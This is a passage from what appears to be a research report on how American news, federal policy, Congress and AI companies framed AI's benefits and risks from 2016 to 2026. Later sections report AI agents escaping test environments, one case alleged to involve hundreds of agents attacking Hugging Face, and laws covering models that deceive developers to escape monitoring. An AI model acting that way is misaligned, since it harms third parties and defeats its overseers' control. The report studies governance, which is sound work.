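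Coverage worldwide seems to have been more hopeful. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, which draws on 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages, reports a trend towards cautious optimism in the two years after the launch. The media-monitoring company Carma classed 57 per cent of 12,000 articles from 2025 as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators in Carma's sample and the most consistently positive. Carma sells this kind of analysis to companies, so its figure deserves less weight than the academic ones.

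Together these comparisons are strong evidence that American news is not unusually optimistic about AI. The promise of endless progress, if newspapers make it anywhere, is more likely to appear in India and China. British newspapers resemble American ones, which suggests that caution about AI is not peculiar to the United States.

### Which dangers make the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined what the negative coverage was about. They used GPT-4o to summarise the harms mentioned in articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. The model found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers could not collect paywalled articles, so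 their American sample complements the three subscription newspapers in Piper and Pearman's study.

Social, economic and environmental harms, such as growing inequality, were the most common category in American articles. They appeared in 37.3 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent in South Africa and 25.1 per cent in Israel. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, appeared in 31.1 per cent of American articles, the lowest share of the six countries. About a fifth of American articles covered discrimination or toxic content, and about a fifth covered misinformation.

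American reporters evidently notice threats to social order, which Jasanoff and colleagues thought American policymakers almost entirely ignored. The exact share of social harms is uncertain because the main category also includes environmental ones, but discrimination and misinformation are clearly social. Policymakers may still ignore harms that reporters notice.

The risks reported also differed with the outlet's politics. The researchers classified outlets using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that judges the political leanings of news organisations.

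| Share of articles covering each kind of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets supplied about 6 per cent of the American articles, or roughly 450, so a few busy websites could have affected their figures, and the examples are more informative. On discrimination, left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had wrongly identified as a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets covered Google's Gemini, which had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots they considered biased against conservatives.

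Such disagreement makes it harder to tell whether Americans see AI's risks as fixable. An editor on the left may want stricter filters to keep a chatbot from repeating hate speech, while an editor on the right may regard the same filters as censorship. Each could run a story that fits the American pattern by naming a problem and a sufficient remedy, but the filters would be the remedy in one story and the harm in the other.

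Some of the coverage breaks the pattern more directly. One left-leaning outlet presented the safeguards as inadequate, reporting that ChatGPT relied on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Some right-leaning outlets warned that AI might destroy humanity, a risk with no upper limit. Allaham and colleagues put both under safety failures and limitations, a category that appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles. The category also includes ordinary malfunctions, so the share of articles describing an unmanageable danger may be far below 20 per cent. In their companion study of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risk was the fifth most common of six risk categories in the news, ahead of only environmental risk.

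### A framework for finding imaginaries in the news

*Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* (Brause, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to code a whole picture of the future, which counting harms or morals does not reveal. It defines an imaginary in public communication as a publicly constructed vision of a desirable or undesirable future that guides action and mobilises resources. A newspaper's vision of a country ruined by AI would therefore count as an imaginary under this definition, though not under Jasanoff's 2015 definition.

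Their framework has six dimensions, which they divide into 12 elements:

- **Vision:** the role the technology will play, and how certain the speaker is about it.
- **Desirability:** how good or bad this would be, for whom, and why.
- **Future:** when and where it will happen.
- **Object:** the particular technology, and the setting in which people will use it.
- **Speaker:** the person or organisation putting the vision forward.
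- **Implications:** what should be done, and who should do it.

To illustrate the framework, Brause and colleagues searched five American newspapers for articles about AI published between January 2012 and July 2021. They used software to sort about 2,370 articles by topic, then read selected articles from each topic until they stopped finding new roles for AI. They describe three of the resulting imaginaries.

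In one imaginary, AI helps fight crime. Facebook uses it to remove terrorist propaganda automatically, and the police use it to identify suspects by their faces. The articles present this as good for governments and victims but ambiguous for everybody else, because the same tools make mass surveillance possible. In another, AI makes daily life easier through voice assistants and connected appliances, including an Amazon microwave that reorders popcorn. Writers were sure this would happen but divided over whether consumers should be pleased, and one warned of "mental obesity". The third is about deepfakes, realistic fake videos that would mislead voters and make people distrust the news. Writers considered this undesirable, said it had already begun and expected it to get worse.

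Technology companies and members of civil society appeared as speakers in all three, while government speakers appeared only in the articles about crime. Brause and colleagues chose the three for their similarities and differences, so the selection shows that rival pictures of AI existed side by side in American newspapers, but not which was most common. All the articles predate ChatGPT. *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, applies the same concept to companies, governments, academics, media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany.

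The framework comes closer to the four checks than a measure of sentiment does, but it does not replace them. A coder would record the action a writer recommends and who is affected, but not whether the writer thinks the action will be enough, who bears the loss, or whether the writer puts a limit on the benefits or the risks. Those affected may not be those who bear the loss. A deepfake may affect a candidate, a platform and a million voters, and none of them may have to pay for the damage or be able to recover it. Researchers could use the framework to test the American pattern if they added questions about these three omissions.

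### When sentiment and the four checks disagree

Three passages from American newspapers show what such a test would involve. Two come from the articles that Brause and colleagues collected. In the Wall Street Journal in 2021, two guest writers from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to the police, argued that the technology would help identify criminals and victims and catch terrorists. They asked Congress to authorise its use "with proper safeguards". An article about deepfakes suggested that politicians, platforms and citizens "might want to prepare", and that policymakers could try to strengthen trust in good reporting. The third passage is from a 2022 Washington Post column by Christine Emba, which Vicsek and colleagues quote. Emba asked what would follow if a Google AI system were truly alive, and wrote that people might have created "something we cannot govern".

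| | Facial recognition | Deepfakes | Google's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Does the writer limit the benefits? | Partly. They concern crime and security, but have no stated limit. | No benefits appear. | No benefits appear. |
| Does the writer limit the risks? | Yes. Safeguards can contain them. | No limit appears. | No. People may lose control. |
| Does the writer treat a named remedy as enough? | Yes. Congress can pass a law. | Unclear. The writer offers several remedies, all tentatively. | No. The danger is that no remedy exists. |
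| Who bears the loss if the remedy fails? | No answer. | No answer. | Humanity, by implication. |

The passages about deepfakes and Google's AI differ on remedies, though a count of sentiment would group them together because both are negative. The deepfake writer thinks that people can do something useful, while Emba raises the possibility that they cannot. If the deepfake writer had said more confidently that platforms could solve the problem by removing the videos, the article would have matched the American pattern on risk while remaining just as gloomy. In 2020 USA Today offered readers a remedy they could use themselves, with a headline about how to spot deepfakes before the presidential election.

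Positive stories can also break the pattern. For example, a report might praise a new scanner for finding tumours early, then add that nobody can predict when it will miss one. Software would probably label that report positive, even though it describes a risk without giving a limit or a fix.

The deepfake passage also shows where two careful coders might disagree. One could say that a writer who lists remedies believes they will work, while another could point out that "might want to prepare" expresses little confidence. The fairest rule is to count a remedy as enough only when the writer says or clearly implies that it will solve the problem, and to code tentative suggestions separately.

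An article's word choice can present a risk as manageable or unmanageable even if it never mentions remedies. Choi and Babcock, in *American Paranoia*, argue that Fox News and the New York Times both present AI as a threat, and they draw attention to the word "erosion", as in the erosion of democracy. Unlike an attack, which people can repel, erosion sounds natural and irreversible. Their evidence is thin. They gave ChatGPT a small selection of articles and asked what each author was afraid of, which assumes the author was afraid. They first noticed the word in ChatGPT's summary, although they then found the theme in the articles themselves. The point about wording is still good, and a coder who looked only for proposals such as new laws would miss it.

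### Does cautionary news refute the pattern?

The 13 keywords that Piper and Pearman count as cautionary are accountability, caution, ethics, fairness, justice, privacy, prudence, responsibility, risk, safety, security, transparency and trust. Only "risk" plainly names a danger. Most of the others are virtues that people could practise or conditions that a law could require. An invented moral such as "Companies must be transparent if they want AI to be safe" fits the American pattern, while "No amount of transparency will make AI safe" contradicts it. A model could reduce both to "transparency" and "safety", and Piper and Pearman would then count both as caution.

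"Exploitation" and "greed", which were among the words most typical of North America, are not on the list. They are harder to reconcile with an optimistic picture, but they are criticisms of people rather than machines. A story about a greedy company may imply that a stricter regulator could restrain it or that the industry is too powerful for anybody to restrain, and the keyword is the same in both cases.

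The 15.1-point gap therefore weakens the claim about unlimited benefits, because North American newspapers drew morals about progress and prosperity less often than newspapers elsewhere. They may still have imagined the benefits they mentioned as limitless, but the news coverage gives that claim little support. The gap weakens the claim about manageable risks less, because much of what the researchers counted as caution may be a demand for precautions, and people seldom demand precautions that they expect to be useless.

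A government can also be confident about a technology while the press is worried about it, as happened after Three Mile Island. Cautionary news about AI is good evidence that warnings circulate widely in the United States. Whether those warnings make readers less willing to accept AI is a separate question, and experiments can answer it better than a count of articles can.

Piper and Pearman have released their data, including the annotations of story morals. Another team could use it to test the pattern on nearly 9,000 articles by checking whether each cautionary moral names a remedy and treats it as enough. Newer articles would also help, since the data ends in September 2024. Piper and Pearman suspect that the morals of AI stories will change less than one might expect, because each region's journalists have settled habits of tone.

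## 2016 to 2026: benefits and risks in American AI policy

Every American administration since 2016 has presented AI as a source of growth with risks that companies or agencies can manage. The administrations have disagreed about which risks matter and whether companies must report their findings to the government. None has published a general plan for who would pay if companies or agencies failed to manage those risks.

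Official texts are closer than newspaper stories to what Jasanoff calls an imaginary, because a president can fund and staff a vision. But a vision that rests on an executive order may last only until the next president takes office.

### Obama, Trump and the existing regulators

In October 2016 President Obama's science and technology advisers published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI could bring growth and social progress if industry, government and the public gave "thoughtful attention to its potential and to managing its risks". They said that when a manufacturer put AI into an already regulated product, such as a car, officials should first ask whether the existing rules dealt with the risk. They did not ask for a general AI law. The Reagan administration had taken much the same approach to biotechnology thirty years earlier.

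The advisers thought that AI able to match people at most tasks was at least decades away, and that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They took job losses more seriously, citing an estimate that automation would put pressure on 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour. That December, Obama's economists proposed stronger unemployment insurance. This is one of the few federal proposals to address who bears a loss from AI, though it covers only lost wages.

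President Trump's first order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), told agencies to "reduce barriers to the use of AI technologies" while protecting privacy and civil liberties. Trump also wanted the government to foster "public trust and confidence" in AI so that the country could realise the technology's full potential. Eisenhower had likewise treated public fear of the atom as a problem to solve. In 2020 guidance, the White House budget office warned regulators not to hold AI to an "impossibly high standard" and told them they need not mitigate every foreseeable risk.

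### A framework for managing risk

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 at the request of Congress. The framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, for example, would put somebody in charge (govern), work out whom a mistake could hurt (map), test how often the software is wrong (measure) and decide what to do about the errors (manage). The hospital could reduce a risk, avoid it, accept it or transfer it, for instance by buying insurance.

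NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more careful than its title, which seems to fit the American pattern of treating risks as manageable. NIST wrote that "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated", and that developers should stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them. It also asked organisations to document the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the fixes, because users and communities are exposed to it.

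NIST therefore came closer than any president to naming the people who bear the loss, though it did not propose to compensate them. It also let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. In the sepsis example, the hospital decides how many missed cases are acceptable, although the risk of dying falls on its patients.

### Biden's order and its reversal

President Biden opened his executive order of October 2023 by describing AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The risks he listed were fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. Several of these are harms to social order, a kind of harm that Jasanoff and colleagues had thought American policymakers largely ignored.

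Biden also made one part of risk management compulsory. Using a law from the Korean War, he required companies to report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any model then known had used. A company had to share a bad result, but the rule did not require it to withhold the model. Like his predecessors, Biden expected the country to enjoy AI's "myriad benefits" by mitigating its "substantial risks".

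Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the website PPC Land. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made "global AI dominance" the national goal. The only fault in AI systems that he mentioned was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

His *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 comes closest of any of these texts to promising unlimited benefits: "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." But it also concedes that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood", which makes it hard to rely on them where lives are at stake. It proposes more research into how the systems work and how to control them, and more government testing for threats to national security.

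America's AI Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. No one had shown that the framework was wrong about any of them. An administration can thus make the risks look more limited by removing some harms from the framework.

| Federal text | Are the benefits limited? | Are the risks limited? | Is a named remedy enough? | Who bears the loss? |
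|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's report, 2016 | No, but they depend on good management | Yes. Superintelligence is too remote to matter yet | Mostly. Existing regulators can adapt | Workers, with public help |
| Trump's order, 2019 | No | Little discussion of them | Largely assumed | No answer |
| NIST framework, 2023 | No | No. Some failures will happen anyway | Not always. Developers may have to stop | Users and communities |
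| Biden's order, 2023 | No | No stated limit | Largely assumed, through tests, reports and agency rules | No general answer |
| Trump's order, 2025 | No | Only bias appears | Removing barriers, with no remedy for accidents | No answer |
| Trump's plan, 2025 | No | No stated limit, but a shorter list of harms | Unclear. Much depends on future research | No general answer |

None of the six texts sets a limit on the benefits, and five do not consider the victim of an AI accident. The harms listed and how much was compulsory changed with the party in power. The pattern fits the texts least well on the size of the risks, where NIST, Biden and even the 2025 plan acknowledged more uncertainty than "manageable" suggests.

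### Washington, the states and the return of testing

The second Trump administration also treated regulation as a danger. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government opposed state rules for the most advanced models because it feared their effect on development. The original grant proposal on imaginaries had already listed over-regulation among the American risks.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote the ban so that states would have to comply to receive certain broadband funds. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and promised a "minimally burdensome" federal framework (quoted in the accounting firm EY's alert on the policy).

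States continued to legislate regardless. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to hack computer systems. Officials had dismissed such concerns for months. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which the government would examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy would make the country lose its technological lead.

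Companies could decline the examination, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order set up a substantial process, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency. By late July, Hess (2026) asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the scheme was really voluntary. The White House finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not judge whether the remedy was enough.

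Over the same summer, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed a series of accidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had reached beyond their test environments. Some had entered other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control. Company staff monitor the models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a board committee makes sure that any problems they find are fixed.

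This follows the American pattern almost exactly. All four layers assume that a company can fix a fault once it has found it. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President Vance spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

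Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Ten years earlier, Obama's advisers had set superintelligence aside as a remote worry.

The accord now has deadlines. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

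### Four governments, one story

The governments of China, France and Germany have also presented AI as unavoidable. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), the source of the similar finding that Oldenburg and Papyshev report, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared these countries' national strategies with American policy documents. They found that the documents contain strikingly similar stories: AI is coming and will disrupt everything, other countries are racing ahead, and the nation's leaders must therefore act. Officials often support the story by appealing to a grand national past. At a White House meeting in 2018, for instance, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios told company executives that nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off.

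The United States, China, France and Germany imagine different futures with AI. American officials expect free companies to invent the future, with the government clearing the way. In 2017, China's government planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use the technology in governing society. In 2018, France's President Macron presented "AI for Humanity", a strategy for the state to steer AI towards the common good. Germany's government promoted "AI made in Germany", hoping to protect the country's industrial strength.

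Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison helps explain why it is so common to assume that risks are manageable. It cannot show what citizens believed, because it is based on official strategies, mostly from the late 2010s. If a technology is inevitable, officials can only decide how to manage it, not whether to have it. Any government can reason this way, and all four in the comparison did. Trusting private companies to manage the risks seems more distinctively American.

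### Europe also manages risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on managing risk, as American policy does, though the two might look like opposites. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as an engineer might, and sorts uses of AI into levels of risk. A spam filter faces almost no new rules. The maker of software that ranks job applicants must assess the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable".

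European legislators decided that the risks of some uses could not be managed. They banned certain kinds of social scoring, for example, and most software meant to detect the emotions of workers or pupils. They also counted damage to fundamental rights, as well as injury, as a harm, and made the rules binding, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the banned uses.

Europe also has clearer rules on who pays for losses. Under a revised directive, member states must treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, though they will still have to prove the defect and the damage. The rules are incomplete because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

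Europe and the United States differ more in how they manage AI than in how much they fear or trust it. The European Union wrote duties and prohibitions into law, while the US federal government has mostly asked companies to check themselves and left the courts to deal with the consequences.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

The United States has no general federal statute on who pays when AI injures someone, so the victim usually has to sue under state law. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that a company or user failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a product liability case, the question is whether the product was defectively designed or lacked a proper warning.

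Such cases can succeed. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jurors put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, an example of how a loss can be divided between a user and a manufacturer.

It is less certain that a chatbot legally counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. The parties later agreed to settle, and no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts also have not decided whether the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts covers text that a model writes.

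A company's terms of service can limit the damages its customers recover, but they do not bind people who never agreed to them. Suppose a small firm's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and deletes its records. The hospital could sue the firm, which may have little money, or the agent's developer, which will argue that it could not have foreseen what the firm asked the agent to do. If the firm had downloaded a free model made abroad, the hospital might be unable to collect damages from anyone.

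The hospital's own insurer might also cover only part of the loss. At the start of 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from ordinary business policies.

State safety laws do little for victims either. After the governor of California vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's 2025 law covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and it goes to the state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a blueprint for governing advanced AI for including liability for severe harms only as one undeveloped principle. Without a workable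 standard of liability, breaching the blueprint's other duties would have few consequences.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

As with nuclear power, private companies keep the profits from AI, while a catastrophe could cost more than they could pay. But Congress has passed no law for AI like the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the nuclear industry's liability, requires insurance and provides a compensation fund. In November 2025, after an OpenAI executive's remark about a government "backstop" for the industry's borrowing caused an outcry, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

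AI companies therefore carry more legal risk than reactor owners, because a jury could in principle bankrupt an AI company. People harmed by AI are also less certain to be compensated. The hospital would have to find the right defendant and prove its case, while a reactor's neighbours would not have to prove negligence.

The biggest AI companies can pay some large claims, but they might not be able to pay the largest. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and it would probably collapse after a disaster that led to the largest claims.

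The history also differs, because AI companies went ahead without the liability cap that nuclear companies had demanded. "Nationalised risk" is the wrong name for the present arrangement, because the Treasury has not taken on the largest losses. Whoever suffers them will bear them unless Congress steps in afterwards.

### The proposals of 2026

The accidents of 2026 made members of Congress much more willing to call AI dangerous. Most responded by proposing stronger management. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a reassuringly simple remedy for a frightening risk: a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

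A September letter to the Senate similarly combines alarm with proposals for managing the risks. Its signatories, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for the states to go further. They called these measures a minimum.

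The FRONTIER Act began as the most conventional of the bills. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long draft of a Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that the damage to state laws would outweigh the good.

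The draft's definitions also affected which dangers companies would have to report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws covered cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but the sponsors left these out of the draft's list of critical safety incidents.

In July the two sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the act would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and would override only new state laws on a few subjects, such as audits. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" and keep the country "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organisation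 Fathom, expressed the American pattern more briefly when he said "we can move fast and still get this right" in a statement on the website Capitol Releases.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committees and none had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised FRONTIER without Obernolte's formal support, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

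Trahan's revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent checkers but would require companies to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would strengthen the management of AI's risks. Licensing also depends on the belief that some models are safe enough to license and that an examiner can identify them, much as the NRC claimed it could with reactors.

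The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. On that description, the hospital in the earlier example would have a much better claim against the developer, so SAFE, unlike the presidents' texts, has an answer to the fourth check.

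It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This departs in part from the usual American approach, which is to let a technology advance and try to contain the damage. Officials could slow the technology itself in case their controls failed to keep up. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could in effect ban AI research done entirely by AI. The sponsors still assume that officials can measure capability well enough to limit it. They would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

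Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, departs from the belief that the risk is manageable. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The magazine objects that the list would cover systems already in use. Like the Delaney Clause, which banned cancer-causing food additives at any dose, the bill would ban a class of things outright rather than set a safe level or require a warning label. But Sanders and Casar would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, so they expect someone to manage the AI that remains.

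None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026, and SAFE was still a draft. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the prospects of some of these ideas, but Trump could veto any bill. The proposals show that a rival picture of technology has reached Congress, though no statute or budget yet supports it.

### The states go to court

State attorneys general began suing OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states did so in October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users. The dispute is over whether the company's safeguards were as good as it claimed, so a state can win without arguing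 that no safeguards could have worked.

In July hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

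The lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. They reject the idea that a machine ran amok. Jasanoff noticed that American accounts of technological failure tend to blame avoidable error, and the lawyers do the same. Their argument also helps a plaintiff, since a court is more likely to hold a company responsible for an accident that better management would have prevented.

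California's lawyers also expect AI to bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, provided that companies develop it safely. But they are alarmed enough to quote current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and to warn that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk.

The suit breaks with the pattern by arguing that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. It asks the court to treat OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Californian officials used the same doctrine against companies that had promoted lead paint. In 2019 those companies agreed to pay $305 million, largely to remove the hazard from homes.

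If California wins, OpenAI may have to pay penalties to the state and change how it tests its models. California is not seeking damages for Hugging Face, which would have to sue separately for them.

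## 2015 to 2026: how AI companies describe benefits and risks

In Jasanoff and Kim's account, the American state regulates and underwrites technology but leaves most of the promotion to private companies. If this is also true of AI, the largest promises should come from companies rather than statutes. Reporters and officials also depend on what companies tell them. Most of the newspaper articles studied by Chuan and colleagues cited company representatives, and executives from six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026.

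Some of these executives have also warned that AI could end human life. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that aimed to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

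Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, published a short essay called *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. He expected AI to help people achieve goals such as "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics", as VentureBeat quoted him. He also wrote of "nearly-limitless intelligence", and few American texts on AI come closer to saying outright that the benefits are unlimited.

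Altman described the danger of an AI shortage most concretely. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he warned that if AI remained scarce, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for the rich. His remedy was cheaper and more plentiful computing power, which OpenAI also needs to grow. He admitted that AI would disrupt the labour market, but Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) criticized him for making no effort to answer people's other fears.

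In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. His main prediction is that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make these discoveries, and scientists could have made many of them years earlier. Amodei infers that biology lacks talent more than laboratory time. If AI supplied the talent and discoveries came ten times as fast, five years would bring fifty years' worth.

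He acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess. He says it is not a hundredfold because cells take days to grow, trials on people take years, and some experiments have to follow others. He is "very skeptical" that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. These limits apply to speed, and he sets few on what biology might eventually achieve. He hopes that today's children will one day think of disease in general as people now think of scurvy.

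Amodei is much less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, build a military lead, and share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition. He compares this offer to "Atoms for Peace", but Eisenhower invited the Soviet Union to take part from the start. Amodei would keep chips from rival states until they accepted the coalition's terms.

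The table applies the four checks to a passage on benefits and a passage on risks from each essay.

| Check | Altman on AI's achievements | Altman on scarce AI | Amodei on biology | Amodei on democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does he limit the benefits? | No. They include "all physics". | No. Abundance is the aim. | In speed, but hardly in extent. | Yes. AI may not help democracy by itself. |
| Does he limit the risks? | No risk appears. | No. Wars could follow. | No risk appears. | No. AI-powered tyranny is "too terrible to contemplate". |
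| Does he treat a named remedy as enough? | Does not arise. | Largely. People need to build more. | Does not arise. | No. He says success is not guaranteed. |
| Who bears the loss if the remedy fails? | No answer. | People who are not rich, and the victims of war. | No answer. | People under authoritarian rule. |

Altman's essay fits the American pattern well. Like Andreessen in his manifesto, Altman offers more technology as the cure for the technology's main danger. Amodei's essay fits the pattern on biology but not on democracy, where he names a remedy and then doubts it.

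### What the essays do for the companies

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett of Columbia University compares the same two essays using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how an author's wording and omissions support someone's power. He finds four rhetorical moves in both.

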